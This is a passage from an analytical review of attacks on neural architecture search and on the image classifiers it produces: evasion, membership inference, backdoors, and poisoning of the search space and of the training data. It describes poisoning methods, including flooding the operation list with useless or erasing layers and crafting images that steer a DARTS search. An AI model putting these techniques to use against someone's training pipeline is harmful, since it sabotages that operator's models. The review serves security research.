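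They tested no search that used a training-free score. They do mention that vulnerability might be related to another measure of trainability used in such scores, the condition number of the neural tangent kernel (a description of how an untrained network would respond to training). A search that ranks networks directly by trainability would select for fast learning more strongly than DARTS does. If the explanation is right, its networks should be at least as easy to attack as those DARTS finds.

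## Whether later measurements confirm the weakness

Independent tests support the 2022 finding on evasion, at least for small images, but contradict it on membership inference. There is strong evidence that architecture affects how well a network resists attack, but much less that searching for an architecture makes networks weaker, because most comparisons change the training, size and building blocks along with the design method.

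### Evasion on four image datasets

*On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) is the closest thing to a replication, though it predates the study it supports. It compared five hand-designed networks (two ResNets, two DenseNets and a VGG) with four to six networks found by architecture search on each of four datasets. The datasets included Flowers-102, which has 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower, and the full ImageNet collection of about 1.3 million images. None of the networks had adversarial training.

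As in the main evasion test of 2022, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) made the whole change in one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) took ten smaller steps. The table gives each group's range of accuracy under attack, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

| Dataset | Hand-designed, one step | Searched, one step | Hand-designed, ten steps | Searched, ten steps |
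|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.1–53.5% | 51.7–66.1% | 20.0–26.2% | 3.2–11.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.1–22.9% | 24.9–34.9% | 4.3–7.4% | 2.3–3.1% |
| Flowers-102 | 54.0–72.2% | 40.1–64.5% | 11.2–27.6% | 2.7–19.3% |
| ImageNet (correct class in top five) | 32.8–61.9% | 47.9–59.6% | 1.6–10.5% | 2.9–6.5% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the searched networks mostly do better than the hand-designed ones against a one-step attack, but every searched network does worse than every hand-designed one against ten-step PGD. Testing only with the one-step attack would therefore have made it seem that search makes networks safer. AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size and was restarted ten times in this study, gives much the same CIFAR results as PGD, so the gap is less likely to reflect only how quickly a short attack makes progress.

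This pattern fits poorly with the idea that searched networks are weak because their loss is smooth. A smooth loss should make a one-step attack especially effective, but on CIFAR that attack generally works worse against searched networks.

Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that hand-designed networks become more robust than searched ones against all attacks as datasets grow or tasks become harder. Their results only partly support this. On ImageNet, DenseNet-169 beats all six searched networks under both attacks, but ResNet-18 and VGG16 lose to all six. On Flowers-102, VGG16 ranks first against PGD, followed by DARTS, a searched network. But VGG16 is the weakest hand-designed network against PGD on the other three datasets, so the outcome can depend on which hand-designed networks are compared.

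On ImageNet, accuracy is 20% to 27% under AutoPGD but only 2% to 10% under PGD, even though AutoPGD is supposed to be the stronger attack. One possible reason is that an attack can stop once the correct class is no longer ranked first, but an answer still counts as right if that class is in the top five.

EfficientNet-B4, the most robust ImageNet network in the study, is an enlarged version of a base design found by automated search. It kept 17.0% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 10.5% for DenseNet-169.

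### Size and training

Larger networks tended to resist attack better in four of the five families that Devaguptapu and colleagues examined. In the fifth, EfficientNet, accuracy under PGD attack peaked at 17.0% with 19 million parameters and fell to 9.4% with 30 million. But the researchers kept the image size fixed, and EfficientNet is meant to use larger images as the network grows, so the fall may not be due to the parameter count alone. Network size could still explain some of the gap between the groups, since the DARTS network on CIFAR-10 has only 3.35 million parameters.

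Differences in training are a bigger problem. The 2020 study used published models where it could and otherwise trained networks until they matched their published accuracy, so the training recipes varied. On CIFAR-100, its ResNet-18 reached a clean accuracy of only 63.9%, against 82.4% for DARTS. When Pang and colleagues trained all their networks the same way, their ResNet reached 79.9% and DARTS 81.7%. However, they used short attacks, while the 2020 study used longer ones. Since both studies found searched networks weaker against multi-step attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, neither the mixed training nor the use of short attacks is likely to explain the whole gap.

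In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022) attacked networks from two evolutionary searches and observed that some pre-processing steps can magnify the attacker's changes to the input.

### Random cells from the same search space

To test whether the search itself was at fault, Devaguptapu and colleagues drew cells at random from the DARTS search space and trained the resulting networks on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. Over four runs, these networks averaged 14.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 7.1% for DARTS, 9.3% for P-DARTS and 9.8% for PC-DARTS. The random networks were also smaller on average, with 2.7 million parameters against 3.4 to 3.6 million, so extra size does not explain their advantage.

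This is the most direct evidence that searching makes networks weaker, because the building blocks and the template stay the same. But the experiment is very small, and the reported spread of 4.7 points around the average extends almost down to PC-DARTS's score. The random networks were also about 1.5 points less accurate on clean images, so the weakness could come from any selection for accuracy, including by a human designer, rather than from early scoring in particular.

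Devaguptapu and colleagues go too far in concluding from the result that the search space is not the source of the vulnerability. The random networks still did worse than all five hand-designed ones, which kept at least 20.0% accuracy. The available operations, the template or the training could explain the remaining gap. Combining several small random networks raised accuracy under PGD to 21.7%, but combinations are generally harder to attack than single networks, so this is weak evidence about the search space.

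### Testing every design in one space

Two later projects avoided unequal training by testing all 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201, the space of four-node cells described earlier. Neither included hand-designed networks, so both provide much better evidence about architecture than about the difference between search and hand design.

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked existing networks, all trained in the same ordinary way, with four methods at several strengths. They compared 408 designs that have the same number of parameters because each has exactly two 3-by-3 convolutions and no 1-by-1 convolutions. Average accuracy under attack ranged from 21% to 40%, so changing a network's design without changing its parameter count can nearly double its robustness.

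Most of the 20 most robust designs in that group applied convolutions in sequence. None had a convolution directly connecting the cell's input to its output, but a skip connection there did no apparent harm. This fits the suggestion that deeper cells are safer, but doesn't support the view that skip connections are generally risky. *When NAS Meets Robustness*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), also found that densely connected designs were more robust.

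Jung and colleagues also measured how sharply the loss curves around an input. Flatter loss surfaces were associated with greater robustness to small input changes, but this relationship did not hold for larger ones. This is further evidence against treating smoothness as a weakness.

They then ran several search methods in the space, with the ordinary goal of clean accuracy and again with the goal of accuracy under a weak FGSM attack. With a method called local search, which keeps trying small modifications to a good design, the change of goal had these effects on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could alter each pixel by one brightness level:

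| Goal of the search | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.65% | 63.95% | 41.17% | 18.74% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 93.86% | 69.10% | 48.27% | 23.18% |

A search for accuracy therefore misses more robust designs whose clean accuracy is less than one percentage point lower. The experiment does not show that the search picks unusually fragile designs, because that would require comparing them with typical designs from the same space, and even its "random search" chose the most accurate of the designs it tried. The searches also looked up the accuracy of fully trained networks, so they do not test whether scoring networks before they are fully trained leads to weaker designs.

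### When the networks have adversarial training

In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the same 6,466 designs on attacked images, three times on each of three datasets. This took about 107,000 GPU hours. The conflict between accuracy and robustness looks very different in the resulting benchmark, NAS-RobBench-201.

Rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the designs in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 8 levels, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under the PGD attack was 0.985 after adversarial training and 0.322 after ordinary training. The lower figure may be partly noise. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) point out in *NERO-Net* that strong attacks would probably push networks without adversarial training close to zero accuracy, which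 leaves little difference to rank.

The benchmark also shows that a design's PGD accuracy after ordinary training is a poor predictor of its PGD accuracy after adversarial training (correlation 0.382). Its clean accuracy after ordinary training is a far better predictor (0.970). Someone who plans to use adversarial training would thus learn more from an ordinary accuracy test than from attacking the network after ordinary training. The correlation is weaker among the best designs, which are the ones a search has to choose between.

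Even so, searching on clean accuracy sacrificed very little robustness in practice. The most robust design in the space kept 48.2% accuracy under PGD. Local search found designs averaging 47.8% when guided by clean accuracy and 48.1% when guided by PGD accuracy. That difference of 0.3 percentage points would hardly matter to most users, though Wu and colleagues present it as a benefit of searching for robustness. Architecture still mattered a good deal, with accuracy under FGSM ranging from about 40% to 70% across the space.

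These results apply to small cells in one fixed template. At least in this space, choosing accurate designs does not lead to fragile networks when the process includes adversarial training.

### A contrary result on membership inference

In *On the Privacy Risks of Cell-Based NAS Architectures*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) started from the same observation as Pang and colleagues, that searches favour cells which converge quickly, but predicted the opposite effect on privacy. They reasoned that such networks usually do nearly as well on new data as on their training data, so a membership attack has less of a difference to exploit.

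Researchers tested how much ten searched and ten hand-designed networks leaked under attack, using four image datasets. The attacker's access ranged from only the predicted label to the full model and some of its training data. The searched networks generally leaked less. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker saw confidence scores and had separate data for practising the attack, nine of the ten searched networks leaked less than every hand-designed one.

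Huang and colleagues blame the conflict on how the earlier study chose its test images. They say the study's released code selected images that the network classified with extremely high confidence, so the sample did not represent the original data. If they are right, the earlier membership inference results are unreliable, but the evasion results are unaffected.

Their own comparison has a serious confounder too. Adding each network's reported test accuracy to the reported gap between its training and test accuracy gives its training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this is close to 100% for all ten hand-designed networks but only 66% to 80% for five of the searched ones. A network that has not fitted its training images responds to them more as it would to new images, whatever its design, so those five had an unfair advantage.

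Undertraining cannot fully explain the result, because at least four of the five searched networks that fit their data must be among the nine that leaked less. But each network had only 15,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the ResNet reached just 65.9% test accuracy, so the result may partly reflect which designs cope best with little data. Huang and colleagues also count EfficientNet as hand-designed, although its base network came from a search, and it had the second-largest gap between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

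### Cell patterns linked to leakage

The same study gives better evidence on architecture. Huang and colleagues took the 2,678 most accurate designs from a collection of searched networks and ran their strongest attack on each. The attack's AUC (0.5 is random guessing) ranged from 0.731 to 0.877, a wide spread for networks that all performed well on their task.

To find the cause, they estimated how replacing each operation or moving each connection would change the leakage. Retraining every variant would have taken too long, so they used a statistical model to predict the AUC. Its predictions correlated only weakly with the measured values (rank correlation 0.375), but the patterns it suggested worked when the researchers altered real networks and retrained them.

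Convolutions attached directly to a cell's inputs were associated with more leakage. Average pooling, which blends neighbouring values, was associated with less, especially in the reduction cells that shrink the image between stages. Changing up to four connections in the reduction cells of ten randomly chosen designs lowered the average AUC from 0.814 to 0.786 and raised test accuracy from 78.7% to 79.6%. Changing up to three connections in both kinds of cell lowered the AUC to 0.780. Both reductions were modest and came without a loss of accuracy.

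Deeper networks also tended to leak less and wider ones more, which agrees with the 2022 suspicion of wide, shallow cells. The study's results therefore contradict the claim that searched networks leak more but support part of the explanation offered for it.

### Recent work and untested fields

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled how searched networks compare with hand-designed ones. *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) compares searched networks with ResNets under attack, but it also changes how the networks learn, so any difference could come from that change. In March 2026, *NERO-Net* still cited the 2020 study and the 2022 evolutionary one as its examples of work comparing searched and hand-designed networks. *HERCULES* (2026) describes the adversarially trained benchmark as a common framework for future work, but that benchmark contains no hand-designed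 networks.

There is some disagreement about harder tasks. Ou, Feng and Sun (2024) report in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* that their searched design transfers well to complex tasks and stays robust. But they searched for robustness from the start, so we cannot infer from their result what an ordinary search would produce.

None of these studies repeats the 2022 comparisons of poisoning, backdoors or functionality stealing. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, notes a similar limit in the robust search methods it covers, which were tested only against evasion attacks.

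The concern about cyber-security, finance and healthcare therefore rests on image benchmarks, mostly with small pictures. No comparable test on malware or network traffic seems to have been published, and the comparisons above don't cover tabular records, medical scans or vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The results may not carry over. For instance, someone disguising malware has to keep the program working, a different constraint from changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels.

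## Searches that reward resistance to attack

An operator worried about weak designs can change the search objective. Pang and colleagues tried this on a small scale by altering the DARTS cell. Later methods, known as robust NAS, score candidates on how well they resist attack. The best of these methods find more resistant designs, but adversarial training improves resistance far more than the choice of design does.

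### Deeper cells and fewer skip connections

Pang and colleagues suspected that shallow cells and skip connections make searched networks easier to attack, because both help a network learn fast. They proposed two changes to DARTS. The first trains the weights for five steps instead of one before evaluating the architecture, which should favour deeper cells but lengthens the search. The second multiplies the skip connection's share by a number below one, which makes the search less likely to select it. An engineer can also rewire a finished cell by hand.

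They compared the original cell with three modified cells on CIFAR-10, using the same attacks as in their main study. One modified cell was deeper, another had 3-by-3 convolutions in place of the skip connections, and the third had both changes.

| Cell | Evasion success, easy case | Evasion success, hard case | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy lost to the backdoor | Membership inference AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
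| Original DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 2.7% | 0.562 |
| Deeper | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 4.6% | 0.534 |
| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 3.0% | 0.531 |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 4.6% | 0.527 |

Functionality stealing also became harder, mostly because of the extra depth. Even with both changes, a seven-step evasion attack succeeded about two-thirds of the time in the hard case, and a longer attack would probably succeed more often.

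The table gives one result per cell and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Size may explain part of the improvement, since a convolution has weights and a skip connection has none. The comparison also omits the modified cells' clean accuracy, although Pang and colleagues say that such changes tend to reduce performance.

Poisoned labels did more damage to the modified cells than to the original, especially to the deeper ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that deeper networks are harder to fit to any data. A more complicated loss surface hinders an evasion attacker, who has only a few steps to follow the gradient, but it also hinders the owner during training, when the network must learn the right pattern from a mixture of right and wrong labels. The deeper network fits both the wrong labels and the clean examples less closely, and the poorer fit to the clean examples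 seems to matter more. This could also be why the backdoor reduces accuracy more in deeper cells, though a bigger drop might at least help the owner notice the tampering.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the one for the main comparison, in which searched networks supposedly suffered more from poisoning because they fitted their data too easily. The two could both be true if the damage is smallest at some intermediate ease of fitting, but then an operator could not use ease of fitting to predict whether a change will increase or reduce the damage. The short poisoning runs also put networks that learn slowly at a disadvantage.

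### Putting the attack into the search

Most robust NAS builds on adversarial training, which solves

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell\left(f_w(x'), y\right)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause by replacing image *x* with some *x'* from the allowed set *S(x)*. Training then adjusts the weights *w* to reduce that loss. In practice, a short PGD attack approximates the maximum, so every training step includes an attack. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) say in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* that this takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

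Training every candidate adversarially would take far too long, so Guo and colleagues used a supernet, a single network whose weights all the candidates share. For each batch of images, they picked a random candidate, altered the images to attack it and trained the shared weights on the altered images. They then drew 1,000 candidates, gave each three more epochs of adversarial training and measured its accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks.

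They used the results to select a family of designs called RobNets. On CIFAR-10, the best RobNet kept 52.6% accuracy under a hundred-step attack, compared with 47.5% for DenseNet-121, the strongest hand-designed network they tested. All the networks received the same adversarial training. The RobNet's lead over ResNet-50 was 8.4 percentage points on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but only 1.5 on CIFAR-100. The advice to use dense connections also came from this work, but denser cells in this search space tend to have more convolutions and therefore more parameters.

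Later methods often replace the full attack with something that needs less computation. *HERCULES* describes two that extend DARTS with an extra term. RNAS compares a candidate's outputs on clean and attacked images. *Robust Neural Architecture Search* (2023), which introduced RNAS, also tried images with added noise instead of attacked ones to save time. RACL estimates the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

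NERO-Net, an evolutionary search from 2026, takes a more direct approach. Valentim and colleagues give each candidate ordinary training and score it on its clean accuracy *C* and on *A*, the share of correctly classified images that it still gets right under attack:

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C A}{C + \beta^2 A}$$

A low value of either *C* or *A* lowers the score. With β = 1, a network with *C* = 0.9 and *A* = 0.1 scores 0.18, while one with 0.5 on both scores 0.5. A network that gives every image the same label is almost impossible to fool on the few images it gets right, so the search penalises such networks separately.

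The search uses FGSM, a one-step attack, to keep the scores above zero. This is a risky guide because searched networks in the 2020 comparison often did well against one-step attacks but badly against ten-step ones. The winning design kept 47% accuracy under FGSM after longer ordinary training. It reached about 40% against AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, but only after adversarial training.

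### A robustness score for untrained networks

Feng and colleagues removed both the attack and the training from the search. They score an untrained network as follows:

$$R = -\exp(tK) \times \left\| \frac{l(x+hz) - l(x)}{h} \right\|_2$$

$$K = \frac{1}{MN^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial \theta_m}\right)\left(\frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial \theta_m}\right)^{\top}$$

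The factor on the right of the first equation estimates how sharply the loss curves around an image. Here *l(x)* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, *z* is the direction an FGSM attack would take, scaled to length one, and *h* is the step size. If the gradient hardly changes over that step, the factor is small.

*K* is related to how fast the network will learn. For each of *M* layers, the method samples 50 weights, θ<sub>m</sub>, and calculates how the network's output *f* for each of *N* images changes with them. It then multiplies these rates of change for every pair of images and averages the products. Feng and colleagues used 11 layers and 25 images. The constant *t* balances the two factors.

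Because of the minus sign, the best scores go to networks with a low *K* and a flat loss around the input. The score therefore counts fast learning as a bad sign, as Pang and colleagues do, but counts a smooth loss as a good one.

The formula starts from an upper bound on the loss under attack, but the score does not guarantee a limit on that loss. The bound requires a quantity calculated on attacked images. Feng and colleagues replaced that quantity with *K*, calculated on clean images, and reversed its sign after finding that a high *K* goes with low accuracy under attack.

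On 223 adversarially trained networks from the DARTS search space, the score's rank correlation with accuracy under attack was about 0.3 (Kendall's tau), which means it put roughly 65 of every 100 pairs of networks in the right order. A score called MGM, designed to predict ordinary accuracy from a quantity like *K*, had a negative correlation. This result modestly supports the suspicion that selecting for trainability produces networks more vulnerable to attack, although in NAS-RobBench-201 the accurate designs were also the robust ones.

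Feng and colleagues scored 1,000 random designs, and most of the top 100 had no skip connections. They regard this result as an error of their method, because networks without skip connections can be hard to train, which usually makes them less resistant to attack. Pang and colleagues, however, recommended removing skip connections, so operators have no settled rule.

### The gain from design and the gain from training

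Feng and colleagues searched by drawing 1,000 random designs and keeping the one with the best score. The search took 0.017 GPU days, or about 25 minutes. The table compares the chosen design with others on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training.

| Network | Origin | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Search cost (GPU days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Hand-designed | 84.09% | 43.22% | None |
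| DenseNet-121 | Hand-designed | 85.95% | 47.46% | None |
| DARTS | Ordinary search | 85.17% | 46.79% | 1.0 |
| P-DARTS | Ordinary search | 85.37% | 48.52% | 0.3 |
| WsrNet | Robust search | 83.94% | 43.91% | 4.0 |
| RobNet-free | Robust search | 85.00% | 48.56% | Over 3.3 (estimate) |
| RACL | Robust search | 83.97% | 48.59% | 0.5 |
| Feng and colleagues' design | Robust search | 85.60% | 49.97% | 0.017 |

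The new design beats DARTS by 3.2 percentage points and P-DARTS by 1.5. P-DARTS came from an ordinary search for accuracy. RobNet-free and RACL match it, and WsrNet does worse, though WsrNet was designed for robustness across a wide range of attack strengths and this test uses only one.

Adversarial training matters far more. In the 2020 comparison, DARTS with ordinary training kept 7.1% accuracy under a ten-step attack. Feng and colleagues measured 49.3% for DARTS with adversarial training under a hundred-step attack. The figures come from different studies, but that can't explain a gap of about 42 points. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy by roughly 12 points, judging by the 97.0% that Pang and colleagues measured for DARTS with ordinary training.

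Pang and colleagues did not test searches that use ordinary training-free scores, but Feng and colleagues report results for two such scores, taken from another paper. After adversarial training, the design chosen by GradNorm had 46.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly worse than DARTS, and the design chosen by SynFlow had 42.45%, clearly worse. The SynFlow design was also much less accurate on clean images, so its weakness may not be specific to attacks.

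*TRNAS* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposed another training-free search for robust designs. Its supplement reports that the search found the best design in NAS-RobBench-201, with 48.1% accuracy under PGD, while SWAP, an ordinary training-free method, found one with 47.2%. AdvRush, which aims for robustness, found one with only 33.0%, so a search with a robust objective can do much worse than an ordinary one.

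In the larger DARTS search space, TRNAS averaged 52.96% accuracy under a twenty-step attack over 20 searches, with a standard deviation of 0.38 points. Its lead over Feng and colleagues' published result of 52.75% is only 0.21 points, which is less than the normal variation between searches. TRNAS took about 0.02 GPU days, so compute is no longer a good reason to avoid robust search. The adversarial training that follows takes much more.

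Networks from these searches are still far less robust than the best available. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and their accuracy under attack ranged from 43.21% to 70.69%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists several leading entries, and all the CIFAR-10 ones, including the top-ranked model, are versions of WideResNet, a hand-designed network. This suggests that someone with enough computing power for a large network and heavy training would gain more from those than from a robust search. It does not show that hand design is better, because the WideResNets are much larger than a 3.4-million-parameter DARTS cell network and are trained differently.

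A robust design may also lose its advantage on new data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, Feng and colleagues' design was more accurate than P-DARTS under a one-step attack (32.8% to 24.4%) but less accurate under a twenty-step attack (15.7% to 22.7%). An operator should therefore repeat the strong-attack tests on the data the network will handle.

### Resistance to other attacks

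Almost all this work concerns evasion. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, describes MORAS, which searches for compromises between accuracy and robustness to several attacks at once. The survey describes the goal of such searches as withstanding adversarial perturbations (altered inputs), which leaves out poisoning and theft.

A search that selects designs for resistance to evasion could make privacy worse. TRNAS and the score from Feng and colleagues both favour convolutions over pooling. In their study of membership inference, Huang and colleagues linked pooling to less leakage and convolutions attached to a cell's inputs to more leakage. Nobody appears to have run membership attacks on the designs these searches select, so the conflict between robustness and privacy is only a possibility.

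### Only the operator can use these remedies

All these methods assume that whoever runs the search wants a robust network. A dishonest operator can leave out the robustness term and claim to have used it, and no one will be able to detect the omission from the wiring of the finished cell.

A good robustness score does not rule out tampering. The score measures how a network responds to small changes to ordinary images, and a backdoor may stay inactive until its trigger appears. An attacker could also use the same tools, reversing the sign of the score to search for the least robust design that is still accurate enough for people to want it.

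## Tampering with the data and building blocks given to the search

An honest operator can still get a bad design if someone else controls part of what goes into the search. Researchers have shown this by tampering with the list of operations and, less successfully, with the training images. The harm they measured was lower accuracy. A backdoor that the victim's own search picks up unnoticed would be worse, but so far researchers have mostly suggested this attack rather than demonstrated it.

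### Useless operations in the search space

*Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search* (Wu, Saxena and Jain, 2021) attacks ENAS. Like DARTS, ENAS trains a supernet with shared weights, but a second network, the controller, picks the candidates. For each layer, the controller chooses an operation and the earlier layers to connect to. The search alternates between training the shared weights on networks the controller has picked and, with those weights fixed, adjusting the controller to favour choices that gave high validation accuracy.

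The attacker only adds entries to the list of operations, which requires no access to the data. A single bad entry does little, because the controller learns that networks containing it score badly and almost stops choosing it. Wu, Saxena and Jain therefore added many copies. With *n* good operations and *q* copies of a bad one, a controller that has not yet learned anything picks a bad operation with probability

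$$\Pr[\text{bad}] = \frac{q}{n+q}$$

With six good operations and 300 copies, the copies make up 98% of the operations. In a twelve-layer network, the size used in the follow-up study, about 79% of the first candidates would contain no good operation.

Learning should eventually correct this, but the copies slow it down. The controller treats each copy as a separate option, so it has to learn separately for each of the 300 that the operation is useless. Meanwhile, it picks a given good operation in a given layer only about once in 306 tries. That operation's shared weights therefore get little training, so it may score poorly even when the controller chooses it. This explanation is inferred from how ENAS works. Wu, Saxena and Jain also attribute the misleading scores to weight sharing, but they did not test a version without it.

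*Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search* (2021), a follow-up by the same three researchers, also tested noise layers. The table gives the test error on CIFAR-10. The search without poison had an error of 25.3%.

| Operation added | 6 copies | 36 copies | 120 copies | 300 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (passes its input on unchanged) | 27.3% | 40.9% | 55.3% | 69.2% |
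| Dropout (erases 90% of values at random) | 34.7% | 50.6% | 73.7% | 82.1% |
| Gaussian noise (adds large random values) | 46.7% | 73.8% | 84.4% | 85.5% |

Both papers include identity in the original list of operations, so an attacker can do a lot of damage by repeating a legitimate entry. Dropout needed 300 copies, or 50 for every good operation, to push the error above 80%. Saxena and colleagues call that number unreasonable, but noise layers had the same effect with 120.

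The first paper concludes that a mixture of bad operations works better than many copies of a single bad operation. This is true for identity but doubtful for dropout, because 120 copies of dropout alone produced a higher error than the 64.6% produced by a mixture of 200 operations.

The 25.3% baseline error is also much higher than the 2.76% that DARTS reached after retraining, so these errors were probably measured on networks still using the shared search weights. Training the chosen designs from scratch might recover some of the lost accuracy, at least where a few good operations had survived.

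### Two operations instead of 300

Saxena and colleagues then reduced the poison to two entries. One was dropout at a rate of 100%, which erases its entire input. The other was a stretched convolution, a 3-by-3 filter that reads points 50 pixels apart. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so eight of the nine points fall on blank padding outside the image, and the filter reads just one image pixel at a time. Adding these two entries to the list raised the test error from 19.8% to 90.0%.

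A network that gives every CIFAR-10 test image the same label has an error of 90.0%, because the test set has equal numbers of ten classes. An error of 90.0% therefore looks more like a numerical breakdown than a controller that learned to choose poor architectures. Saxena and colleagues expected full dropout to produce zeros or "not-a-number" values, which computers return for invalid calculations. Once a not-a-number value enters the shared weights, it corrupts every later calculation that uses them.

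Other results in the same paper make the attack look erratic. Six copies of full dropout gave an error of 37.6%, and six stretched convolutions gave 42.9%. A mixed set gave only 31.8%, even though it contained both fatal operations by the paper's definitions. If those definitions are right, the pair does not ruin every search that includes it, and the paper does not explain why.

Either version would be hard to hide from an operator who reads the list. Three hundred copies of one operation stand out, and a layer that erases all its input is an obvious mistake. The researchers tested only ENAS, so the attack may not carry over to other searches. DARTS, for example, keeps the single strongest operation on an edge, so its final choice would not combine the shares of identical copies.

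### Correctly labelled poison

In *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024) altered the images used in a DARTS search but left the operations unchanged. Their attacker controls up to 10% of the data, perhaps by posting images on websites where the operator collects them. Every image keeps its correct label, and no pixel changes by more than 16 of its 255 brightness levels, so someone checking the data by eye would probably miss the changes. The attacker also knows the victim's algorithm and search space, so the test favors the attacker.

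Coalson and colleagues ran DARTS in reverse to search for the architecture with the highest loss, a method they call anti-search. Over five runs, the resulting designs averaged 93.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after normal training, compared with 97.20% for ordinary DARTS and 96.88% for randomly drawn designs. The worst design's main cell had no convolutions and consisted almost entirely of pooling. These figures suggest that any attack of this kind can do only limited damage, since even a poisoning attack that steered DARTS to the anti-search designs would lower accuracy by less than four percentage points.

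The next step was to make images that push the search towards such a cell. If *C* is the set of convolutions and *L* is the ordinary loss on the poisoned images, the attacker tries to minimise

$$L_{adv} = \sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_{o \notin C} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_o^{(i,j)}} \;-\; \sum_{o \in C} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_o^{(i,j)}}\right)$$

DARTS moves each α against its gradient, so an operation with a negative gradient gains a larger share. A low *L<sub>adv</sub>* therefore means that the poisoned images raise the shares of pooling and skip connections and lower those of convolutions.

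Rerunning the search after every change to the images would take too much computing power, so Coalson and colleagues prepared supernets in advance and kept them fixed. They used either one supernet trained for 50 epochs or six saved at different stages of training. In each of 250 rounds, they added the current changes to the images, applied the random flips and crops that training would use, averaged the objective over the supernets and adjusted the pixels. They also left out the random restarts and the simulation of the victim's next training steps that earlier poisoning attacks had used.

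### Random wrong labels did more harm

To isolate the effect of poisoning on the design, Coalson and colleagues ran the search on poisoned data and then trained the chosen architecture on clean data. They compared their attack with two simple alternatives, adding random noise to the images and assigning random wrong labels. They averaged each accuracy figure over five runs.

| Attack | 1% of data | 5% of data | 10% of data |
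|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted poison, one supernet | 97.03% | 97.26% | 97.12% |
| Crafted poison, six supernets | 97.07% | 97.07% | 97.18% |
| Random noise | 97.15% | 97.19% | 97.06% |
| Random wrong labels | 97.05% | 96.20% | 96.37% |

The crafted poisoning data was no more effective than noise, and its largest effect, 0.17 percentage points, is within the normal variation between runs. Mislabeling 5% of the images lowered accuracy by one percentage point, which made the architecture DARTS found slightly worse than one picked at random from the same search space, and mislabeling 10% did no further damage.

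The worst design from the mislabelled data had one convolution in its main cell and otherwise only skip connections. Coalson and colleagues suggest that DARTS may favour skip connections because they are less likely to add to the error when the labels contradict the images. An operator would normally train the final network on the same mislabelled data, so the total harm could be greater than the table shows.

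The crafted poison struggles mainly because the attacker's goal conflicts with the victim's. In a typical targeted poisoning attack, the attacker wants the network to misclassify one particular image, and the network can do that while still learning everything else correctly. Here, the attacker wants the search to reject convolutions, but convolutions reduce the loss on the clean images. Even at the largest budget, there are nine clean images favouring useful operations for every poisoned image. Wrong labels avoid this conflict because they make the task itself less certain rather than steering the search towards a particular design.

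Coalson and colleagues also think the poison fitted the attacker's own supernets too closely to work well on the victim's. DARTS probably weakened the attack further because it adjusts α using only the validation half of the data. The researchers picked the images to poison at random, so roughly half of them would have landed in the training half, where they could not affect α directly.

The journal version of *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (2025) extended the study to four search algorithms, four attacks and a second dataset, CIFAR-100. The drops in accuracy were still small, but a search may improve accuracy by only a few points, and poisoning could remove much of that gain. Algorithms that train networks during the search were the least robust. Training-free methods were the most robust, but their designs performed about as well as random ones, so poisoning could hardly make them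 worse. Searches could also produce improved designs using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in place of the intended images. This suggests that a search can succeed without depending much on the details of its data, which would help explain why small changes to a few images have so little effect.

### Sabotage and hidden weakness

An attacker who pushes the error to 80% or 90% wastes the operator's time and computing power, but nobody would deploy the result. Smaller losses are easier to miss. Coalson and colleagues point out that an operator who gets 96.2% accuracy cannot know that clean data would have given 97.2%. The operator may keep repeating the search, hoping for a better result. Training a few random designs from the same search space would reveal the problem, because a search that cannot beat them has either gone wrong or offers no benefit over choosing at random.

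A network that was accurate but easy to attack would pass this check. Coalson and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether poison can steer a search towards such a network. The conflict of goals would probably be weaker in that case, because Jung and colleagues found that designs with equal numbers of parameters can differ nearly twofold in their accuracy under attack. An attacker might therefore be able to favour a fragile design without giving up much clean accuracy. The poison would still have to work on a supernet the attacker has never seen.

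### Backdoors planted in a victim's search

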